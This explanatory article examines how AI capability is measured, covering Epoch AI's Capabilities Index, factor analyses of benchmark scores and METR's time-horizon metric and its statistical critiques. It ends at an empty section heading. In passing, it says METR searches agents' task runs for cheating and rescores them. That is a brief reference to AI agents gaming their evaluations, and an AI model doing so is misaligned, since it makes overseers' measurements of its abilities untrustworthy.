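The zero point and the units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to zero, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI has since stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These scores therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

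### The latest values

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The table lists this score with some earlier ones. Epoch AI calculated the score for Gemini 3 Pro with an older method.

| Model | ECI |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 (fixed) |
| GPT-5 | 150 (fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
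| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The newer method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model rather than one best guess. It changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Its main benefit is that Epoch AI can now estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another, which a ranking doesn't show. For instance, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

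These probabilities cover statistical uncertainty under the model and take the benchmark results as given. Many of those results come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. On ARC-AGI, a harness that raised a model's expected score from 50% to 74% would have the same effect as five extra points of capability, which is the whole gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Including other benchmarks would reduce the effect on the model's overall score, unless the same company's harness helped on those too.

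Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this and describes two precautions. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself, and it collects results from independent leaderboards that publish every score. The *FAQ* also acknowledges that neither precaution helps if a developer has trained a model specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

### Which benchmarks count most

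The ECI isn't an average, and nobody chooses the weights directly. They follow from the formula. If two benchmarks are equally noisy, the information each one gives about a model's capability is proportional to

$$\alpha_b^2 \, s\,(1-s)$$

where *s* is the model's expected score. Take WeirdML and ARC-AGI again. For a model at 150, ARC-AGI gives almost six times as much information as WeirdML, because its slope is steeper. For a model at 174 the order reverses, and WeirdML gives about five times as much, because nearly everything at that level scores close to 100% on ARC-AGI.

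Different benchmarks determine the index for weak and strong models. For frontier models, most of the information has to come from the hardest benchmarks, whose difficulty is least certain. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because most models had scored near zero on them. They also think their collection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a high ECI may depend a good deal on a model's mathematics scores.

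The weights also depend partly on how benchmark makers group their questions. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, its questions would count roughly twice without adding any new information. Ho and colleagues point this out. They could have avoided it by analysing individual questions, but for many benchmarks only the overall score is available. They chose breadth over precision, which seems reasonable for an index of general capability.

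### One factor or several

A single number is a fair summary only if benchmark results rise and fall together. Psychologists have a standard tool for checking this, called factor analysis. It starts from a table of correlations between tests and looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, or factors, that could have produced them. With one factor, a model's score on benchmark *b*, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

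$$x_b = \lambda_b\, g + e_b$$

Here *g* is the model's level on the factor, λ is the benchmark's loading (how closely its scores follow the factor), and *e* is whatever is specific to that benchmark. The squared loading is the share of the variation in scores that the factor explains. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If one factor explains most of the correlations in the table, researchers call it a general factor.

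Early studies of language models differed on the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three among 29 models, whereas Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one that explained 65.6% of the variance. The newer evidence for a single factor is stronger. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They used parallel analysis, which retains a factor only if it explains more variance than one would expect from random data of the same size. Only one factor met this criterion, and it explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor accounted for more than half of the variation on each.

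Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, got a very different result when they analysed 60 models on 44 tasks. They found eight factors, including ones they labelled long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning.

Part of the disagreement comes from the method. Maimon and colleagues looked for enough factors to explain 85% of the variance, so a single factor that explained 75% would not have been enough. They also recommend rotating the factors, a mathematical step that makes each one easier to name but can spread a general factor across several of them. The tasks and models differed too. Their tasks included many older language tests, such as judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, and their open models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. A general factor tends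 to look weaker when the models are closer together in overall ability.

Maimon and colleagues say that eight is not the one correct number. Their result is compatible with the single factor because a set of scores can have one strong common dimension and several smaller ones. Desai and colleagues' results are also consistent with this, since a single ability worked well for some pairs of benchmarks and badly for others.

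Epoch AI's own data contain a second dimension. Ho and colleagues describe a principal component analysis by Greg Burnham, which finds the directions in which models differ most. Two components explained most of the variance, and the first roughly matched the ECI. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Claude models.

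The same pattern appears in the one-number model's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic had put more effort into code and Google DeepMind more into images.

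A single capability score for each AI model accounted for 81% of the variation on average in benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% in those with more than 25. These figures slightly overstate how well the formula predicts scores, because it was fitted using the same scores, but they are still high for a formula with one number per AI model. The rest of the variation includes noise, but also the kind of specialisation that a company choosing a coding agent would most want to know about.

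### Model size as a rival explanation

A general factor shows that benchmark scores are correlated, but not why. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that much of the reason is model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so if an analysis ignores size, what looks like general ability can actually be size.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Six models take a coding test and a translation test:

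| Model | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 20% | 30% |
| Small 2 | 30% | 20% |
| Medium 1 | 50% | 60% |
| Medium 2 | 60% | 50% |
| Large 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Large 2 | 90% | 80% |

Within each size, models that are better at coding are worse at translation, even though the two tests correlate at 0.92 across all six models. The high correlation is therefore weaker evidence of a common ability than it looks. Someone choosing between two large models would be wrong to assume that the one better at coding is also better at translation.

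Kearns finds a fault in each of two existing approaches. Factor analysts relate scores to unobserved abilities but leave out model size. Leaving out size is harmless with people, because nothing comparable dominates human test results. Computer scientists who study scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size and its performance, account for size but treat benchmark scores as if they contained no measurement error, so their estimates of capability fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

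Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two. An AI model's size influences its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its scores, which also contain some error. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in a capability, and a score can measure a capability inaccurately.

Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The combined model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise needless complexity, and the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared. The combined model also predicted results on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than the scaling-law approach did. The prediction result is more persuasive because a model that fits known data well for bad reasons is less likely to predict new data well.

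The exercise would be harder to repeat for the models at the top of the ECI, because their developers mostly don't publish their sizes. There is also good evidence that the ECI measures more than size. In Ho and colleagues' original estimates, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the first GPT-4 (1.66 to 1.60), and o3-mini at its high setting scored higher than GPT-4.5 (2.29 to 2.09). OpenAI hasn't disclosed how large any of these models are, but the "mini" models are almost certainly much smaller than the ones they outscored. Ho and colleagues also estimate that the training computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. That estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, but any value near the middle of the range would mean that capability has risen for reasons other than scale.

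A broader form of Kearns's objection still holds, however. Anything that raises all of a model's scores together, such as size, better training data or longer reasoning, will produce a general factor. Cars built between 1920 and 2020 would show one too, because the newer cars would be faster, safer, quieter and more reliable, though no single property of a car makes it all of those things. The factor would help a buyer choose between a 1930 car and a 2010 car, but it would be a poor guide to choosing between two cars from 2020. It also would not explain how an engine works.

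What causes the factor therefore makes little difference when ranking models from different years. But the claim that language models have a general ability in the psychologists' sense, where improving the ability would improve performance on tasks nobody trained for, depends heavily on the cause, and correlations among benchmark scores can't establish that claim.

### A strong general factor with uneven models

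Even a perfect correlation between two tests says nothing about whether any single model is equally good at both. Consider three invented models:

| Model | Puzzles in text | Puzzles in images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 75% | 35% |
| C | 90% | 50% |

The two columns correlate perfectly, and factor analysis would find a single factor that explains all the variation. But all three models score 40 points lower with images. The ECI formula would account for this gap by assigning the image test a higher difficulty. The models' capability scores would not reveal the weakness, because the index cannot distinguish a weakness that all models share from a test that is simply hard.

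Comparing models with people can separate a test's difficulty from a weakness in the models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave both a puzzle from intelligence testing, in which the test-taker must complete a three-by-three grid of patterns. Models generally did better when the patterns were strings of characters than when they were pictures. People found the characters harder, scoring about 44% on them, against 81% on pictures in an earlier study. The picture version was therefore not harder in itself, and the models' lower scores on it came from their own weakness with pictures.

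A second task involved searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the ones already known to be empty. In one condition, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 on the same search when the information in the images was also written out. All the models in the study date from 2025, so later ones may have narrowed these gaps, but a rising ECI wouldn't show whether they had.

One of the study's tests also seems to measure something the general factor misses. Haznitrama and colleagues' three tasks together correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. The picture puzzles alone correlated at only 0.09 with that average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2. These comparisons included at most ten models, and the one with ARC-AGI-2 included only six, so all three correlations could change a good deal with more data. If they hold up, some benchmarks measure a common visual ability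 that the usual general average leaves out.

Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no finite set of tests can measure generality, and they compare the attempt to a museum of everything in the world. Somebody has to choose what goes into the collection, and the choice reflects what was convenient or interesting to test. Adding more benchmarks makes the collection larger, but it is still a selection and, by their argument, still can't measure generality.

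A defender of the index can answer that a sample can be informative without containing everything, as long as results on it predict results elsewhere. Ho and colleagues have some evidence on this. They used their capability estimates to predict METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and used the rest to check it. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

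We would hope for this result from a measure of something broader than any one test, but it is evidence about software tasks, which the collection already covers well. A doctor can rely on a blood sample from one arm because blood circulates, which is an independent reason to believe that the blood in the other arm is similar. Nobody has a comparable reason to believe that tests of mathematics, code and factual knowledge resemble a week of negotiating with suppliers. The reply to Raji and colleagues is good wherever someone has checked the prediction, but it is untested elsewhere.

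Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the ECI to an IQ test, which aims to measure an ability useful across many tasks, and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

People use the ECI to rank models and to judge how fast AI is improving. The second use requires a ten-point gain to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear and suggests that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150.

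This is true in the sense that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in the logarithm of a model's odds on a given benchmark, as long as the formula fits. A score of 80%, for example, is odds of 80 to 20, or 4. The formula implies that ten more points of ECI multiply a model's odds by the same factor wherever the model starts. That factor is about 8 for ARC-AGI and 2.2 for WeirdML.

But nothing in the data forces anyone to measure capability that way. Suppose an analyst prefers a scale on which every ten ECI points double the number:

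$$T = 2^{(C-130)/10}$$

If *B* is a benchmark's difficulty converted in the same way, the formula for the score becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+(B/T)^{k}}, \qquad k = \frac{10\,\alpha}{\ln 2}$$

This predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark as the original. Only the numbers attached to the models are different:

| Model | ECI | Converted scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 1.0 |
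| GPT-5 | 150 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 21.1 |

On the ECI, the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is four times as large as the step from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2. On the converted scale, the first step is about half as large as the second. No benchmark result could show which scale is right, because both predict the same results. The order of the models is the same on both scales, but the sizes of the gaps between them depend on a convention.

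Epoch AI partly answers this objection in the *FAQ*, where it cautions that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. When the index began, for example, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. With this sensible caution, the ECI is a respectable scale of benchmark performance. But the caution doesn't justify the stronger suggestion that equal steps are equally impressive, since "impressive" is a judgement about the world outside the benchmarks.

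Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. A change of scale can't easily explain this, because smoothly stretching the scale can turn a straight line into a curve but can't remove a sudden bend.

The choice of benchmarks could explain the acceleration. It began at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are especially good at mathematics and code. If the benchmarks that carry the most weight above the level where the acceleration began also favor mathematics and code, these models' scores would rise faster on the ECI than on a more balanced collection. The improvement would then be real but narrower than "AI capabilities" suggests. METR's time horizon also began growing faster in 2024, which is some confirmation of the acceleration,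 but its tasks are largely software tasks, so it could share the bias.

There are also statistical reasons for caution. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting accelerations, and found that it raised a false alarm 38% of the time, on average, when progress was perfectly steady. On the real scores, the method estimated a speed-up by a factor of 1.95, just under their threshold of 2. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, and Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI is now speeding up AI research, but they add that this score is only one data point.

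### Profiles of abilities and demands

Judging whether a model can do a particular job takes more detail than the ECI's single score provides. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou et al., 2025) rates how much each task demands of each of several abilities, which gives the task a demand profile. A model can have a profile of its levels on the same abilities, and comparing the two profiles predicts how the model will perform on that task.

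Here is an invented illustration with three abilities, rated from 0 upwards:

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reading images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's level | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B's level | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demands of a legal question | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Demands of a wiring diagram | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Assume that a model has to meet every demand to succeed, and that its chance of meeting each one follows the simple item response formula. Multiplying the three chances gives

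$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_k \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_k-d_k)}}$$

where θ is the model's level on ability *k* and *d* is the task's demand for it. Model A has a 47% chance on the legal question and Model B has 25%. On the wiring diagram, Model A has 10% and Model B has 32%. The ECI formula can't reproduce this reversal. With one capability per model, whichever model is ahead on one benchmark must be ahead on all of them.

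Another advantage of rated demands over estimated difficulty is that a person can rate a new task before any model has tried it, whereas the ECI can place a benchmark on its scale only after several models have attempted it. The ratings also help check whether a benchmark's name fits what it tests. They can show that most questions in a "reasoning" test demand a lot of knowledge and little reasoning, which statistical fitting would not reveal.

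Maimon and colleagues started instead with scores and also found mismatches of this kind. GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of questions and answers, but GPQA belonged to a factor for graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA to one for understanding long documents. A test of summaries and a test of arithmetic shared a factor that seems to reflect exactness. The factors also showed clearly different strengths in two models with almost identical ratings (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

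Both kinds of profile depend on judgement. Someone has to decide which abilities to rate, and if two raters disagree about how much reasoning a task needs, the prediction will depend on whose rating is used. The abilities on the list are likely to be the ones that matter for people, but people and models can find different parts of the same task hard, as with the puzzles in Haznitrama and colleagues' study. Deriving factors statistically avoids assuming that the same abilities matter for models, but researchers still have to name the factors afterwards (Maimon and colleagues used language models to suggest names), and a different set of models or tasks could produce different factors.

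A profile also gives up the single line on a multi-year graph that made the ECI attractive. As a compromise, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics alongside the general one. Each uses only a chosen set of benchmarks, and a model can lead on one while trailing on the other.

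## METR's time horizon: a general score in units of human time

An ECI score can be interpreted only by comparison with other ECI scores. METR also gives each agent a single number for general ability, but expresses it in hours and minutes of human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half of the time. For example, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

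*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. It estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The paper's graph of this trend spread far beyond the field. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026), published in Transformer, describes researchers, engineers and business people posting screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

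### How METR calculates a horizon

The method is an item response model in which a task's length stands in for its difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the version used for most of 2026:

1. METR assembles a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original suite had about 170. It combined tasks from two existing sets, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 shorter new ones. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
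2. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years of relevant experience on average.
3. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes.
4. The agent attempts each task six times. METR searches the runs for cheating, and reviewers decide which ones to rescore.
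5. A computer fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic. If *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

A higher α means a more able agent. The slope, β, determines how fast the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *q* gives

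$$t_q = 2^{\,\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

Consider a hypothetical agent with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. At the 50% horizon, the log odds are zero, so the exponent is 4.2/0.6 = 7 and the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At the 80% horizon, the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is 1.386, so the exponent is (4.2 − 1.386)/0.6 = 4.69 and the horizon is about 26 minutes.

| Length of task for a person | Agent's predicted chance of success |
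|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 24% |

Both horizons come from the same two parameters, so improving on long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose a new version of this agent solves a few more very long tasks, which flattens its curve to a slope of 0.5 and raises its 50% horizon to 158 minutes. Its 80% horizon would then fall to 23 minutes, even if it had become no worse at short tasks.

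METR also groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

METR plots each agent's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date to get the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the release dates play no part in fitting the curves, so nothing in the method forces the horizons to grow exponentially over time.

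### What the number does not mean

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, wrote a note for METR about how people misread it. The most common misreading is that an agent with a two-hour horizon can work on its own for two hours. The two hours are how long the work would take the person the agent replaces. When an agent completes a task, it usually takes much less time than the person would.

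An agent with a 50% chance of success on average at its horizon can have a much higher or lower chance on individual tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could delegate the first third with some confidence, but couldn't identify those tasks from the horizon alone.

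Kwa also warns that people cannot necessarily hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The formula gives a horizon for any level of reliability, and for the invented agent the 99% horizon is 38 seconds. But Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98% and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

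The people who were timed on the tasks were new to each problem. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who would need longer than someone who already knows the code. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. The horizon also applies only to the kinds of task in the suite, and Kwa reports that horizons in other fields can differ by orders of magnitude.

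Finally, the estimates are imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise because both attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

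### Five questions about validity

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in October 2026. They describe the time horizon as a case of "capability anchoring", which means expressing an agent's ability in units that come from outside the test. The analyst first estimates abilities and difficulties from the results, then relates the difficulties to something people understand, such as working time. Nguyen and Fithian argue that a measure of this kind is valid if the answers to five questions are favourable:

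1. Are the tasks representative of the real work that readers have in mind?
2. Are one ability per agent and one difficulty per task enough to describe the results?
3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, does it capture something of interest, and has the tester measured it well?
4. Does human time predict which tasks the agents find difficult?
5. Is the relation between human time and difficulty the same for short tasks as for long ones?

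They assume favourable answers to the first three questions and test the last two, which they call predictiveness and comparability. Most earlier critics had focused on the first three.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from the data. Difficulty could rise quickly over some task lengths and slowly over others, but could not fall as tasks got longer. The relation was the same for all 26 models.

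The simpler of their two models changes only the shape of the relation. The fuller one also gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on its length and family, and allows for the similarity between repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, as METR's formula implies, an agent's runs on a task would all have had the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of six tasks.

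To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models were more accurate, on all 12 measures they used, than a version of METR's formula in which all agents share one slope. The improvement came mainly from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual agents it was too small to distinguish from chance.

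### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Across the whole suite, human time predicted difficulty for the AI models well. But between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was on average only slightly harder for the models than one that takes 3 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty again rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time.

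Two increases that look equal on METR's graph can therefore be very unequal achievements. Going from 3 to 30 minutes and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings. Suppose that a doubling adds 1 unit of difficulty in the steep part of the relation and 0.1 in the flat part, and that the slope is 0.6.

| Agent's current horizon | Task ten times as long | Extra difficulty | Chance of success now |
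|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.33 | 45% |
| 30 minutes | 5 hours | 3.32 | 12% |

To multiply its horizon by ten, the first agent needs to raise its success rate on 30-minute tasks from 45% to 50%, while the second needs to raise its success rate on five-hour tasks from 12% to 50%. The direction of the effect is correct in this example, but the size of the real contrast depends on how flat the flat part of the curve is.

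The problem affects estimates for older models more than those for current frontier models. The models with horizons in the flat stretch were mostly from the GPT-4 era, and all the formulas gave nearly the same results for the strongest models. Still, the problem suggests caution with statements such as "the horizon grew fivefold" when the growth began at four minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model also estimates each agent's ability without reference to minutes. When they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's graph, the results almost matched METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. The rescaled abilities were closer to the published horizons than the model's own horizons were.

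This happens because METR's 50% horizon is 2 to the power of α/β, so its logarithm is an ability score, α, divided by a slope, β. The estimate of α uses the agent's results on every task in the suite, so a flat stretch in the middle barely changes it. But the flat stretch does make the conversion from ability into minutes inaccurate. METR's graph is therefore a good record of how able the models are at tasks like these, but some of the labels on its vertical axis are wrong. The agreement also means that exponential growth in the horizon and steady growth in the ability score are the same finding in different units.

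### What can shift a model's exact horizon

If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be right, because the line on the logarithmic graph would move up without changing slope. Many criticisms of METR's human times would likewise change the horizons but not the doubling time.

One concerns people who tried a task and failed, whose attempts METR leaves out of the average. If someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, so leaving the attempt out makes the task look shorter than it is. In the note, Kwa defends the omission by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but concedes that counting the failures would lengthen the times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*,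 measured the effect in November. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn two hours into between 2 hours 34 minutes and 2 hours 56 minutes.

Other choices of whom to time would shorten the horizons instead. People who know a project would finish sooner than METR's newcomers, and Kwa notes that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster too. Because people differ, no task has a single correct human time. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could be anything from 52 minutes to 4 hours 36 minutes.

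METR also had no valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Including the uncertainty in all the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, which is small compared with their original width. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried.

For recent models, the shortage of long tasks matters more than any of this. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger suite, TH1.1, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. This narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

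About a month later, in February, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. It had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that take humans longer than eight hours at least once. When an agent can do most of the hardest tasks in a suite, the suite can show little about how much further its ability extends. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

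At this level, decisions that once hardly mattered start to affect the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 argues that luck or overfitting on a few of the longest tasks can also raise an agent's horizon considerably. The post gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose accuracy on tasks of two to four hours was still low at the time. This is a good reason to distrust a single model's position on the graph, but it is a weaker explanation for a rise that continues across many models from competing companies, unless all the companies are preparing for the same kinds of task.

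### What can change the trend

An error changes the doubling time only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones, or new models differently from old ones. Kwa argues that the long-run trend is fairly robust even to such errors. The task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR's times were correct for the shortest tasks but gradually rose to twice the true value for the longest, the error would add one doubling to those 13 and change the trend by about 8%.

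The recent trend is more sensitive to errors in estimated task lengths because it covers far fewer doublings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later, which implies a doubling every 3.3 months. If METR had overestimated the length of the long tasks by a factor of two but estimated the one-hour tasks correctly, the second horizon would be six hours and the doubling time 4.6 months.

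An error like this is quite possible, because people had set the times for only five of the 31 longest tasks. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with observing that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The bias could also run the other way. ErnestScribbler asks whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which only METR has the data to check. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and progress would have been faster than the graph shows.

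The change to the TH1.1 suite shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. METR re-estimated 14 models, including these:

| Model | Original suite | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
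| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time for the trend since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Nguyen and Fithian's result may explain part of the fall in GPT-4's horizons. They lie in the flat stretch, where a straight line fits the data badly, and a badly fitting line tends to move when the mix of tasks changes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but considers the new suite enough of an improvement to justify the change in what it measures.

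The starting date affects the doubling time even more than the suite does. From 2019 onwards, the doubling time is about 196 days with either suite, though METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models. Since 2024, it is 89 days on TH1.1. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year and the second by about 17. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the new pace at about tenfold a year and notes that the first hint of a speed-up in the original paper was based on six data points. It predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent gains, uses a sizeable share of the computing budget.

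Shash42 raises a more basic doubt about the exponential shape, which can be predicted from the models' accuracy on HCAST alone. If a suite's tasks are spread evenly over 13 doublings of human time, an agent that solves most tasks below its horizon and few above it will gain about 1.3 doublings of horizon for every 10 points of accuracy. If accuracy rises by 10 points a year, the horizon will multiply by about 2.5 a year, so a steady gain in percentage points will appear as exponential growth.

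This is correct, and it fits with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that horizons are nearly identical to plain ability. But the trend is still real, because accuracy could have stalled once the tasks exceeded an hour, and it didn't. The speed of the exponential growth, however, depends on human time being a sensible measure of difficulty, and a suite whose tasks covered a narrower range of times would have shown slower growth from the same gain in accuracy.

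### Cleaner tasks than real work

Better statistics can't make up for tasks that are unlike the work readers care about. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, unclear aims and results that no program can judge. Witkin objects to the inference that a longer horizon means agents will replace knowledge workers, and that inference needs evidence about this kind of work.

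METR concedes much of this. Its researchers found in the original study that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later that agents scored lower when people judged the whole result. Kwa adds two reasons why the suite may overstate the models' abilities. Developers can train a model by trial and error on any task that a program can grade, so the gradable tasks in a benchmark resemble those the models were trained on. Benchmark makers also tend to choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, which could favour the kinds of work where progress is fastest.

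If real work were harder than the suite by a constant factor, the horizons would be too long as a measure of that work, but the trend would still be right. If the gap widened over time, the trend would be wrong too, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that it is widening. The paper compares 80% horizons on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. The horizons on METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

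The exact ratios deserve little weight. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from ECI scores because METR had not measured those models, and the companies' staff may not have judged time and success as METR does. Five months is also a short period for comparing growth rates. Still, a difference of more than thirtyfold is much larger than the factor of 2.3 that disagreements about human times can explain. Anyone who uses the trend to forecast what AI will do inside a company needs to know whether AI is improving at the same rate on both kinds of work, and METR's suite can't show that.

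### The update of November 2026

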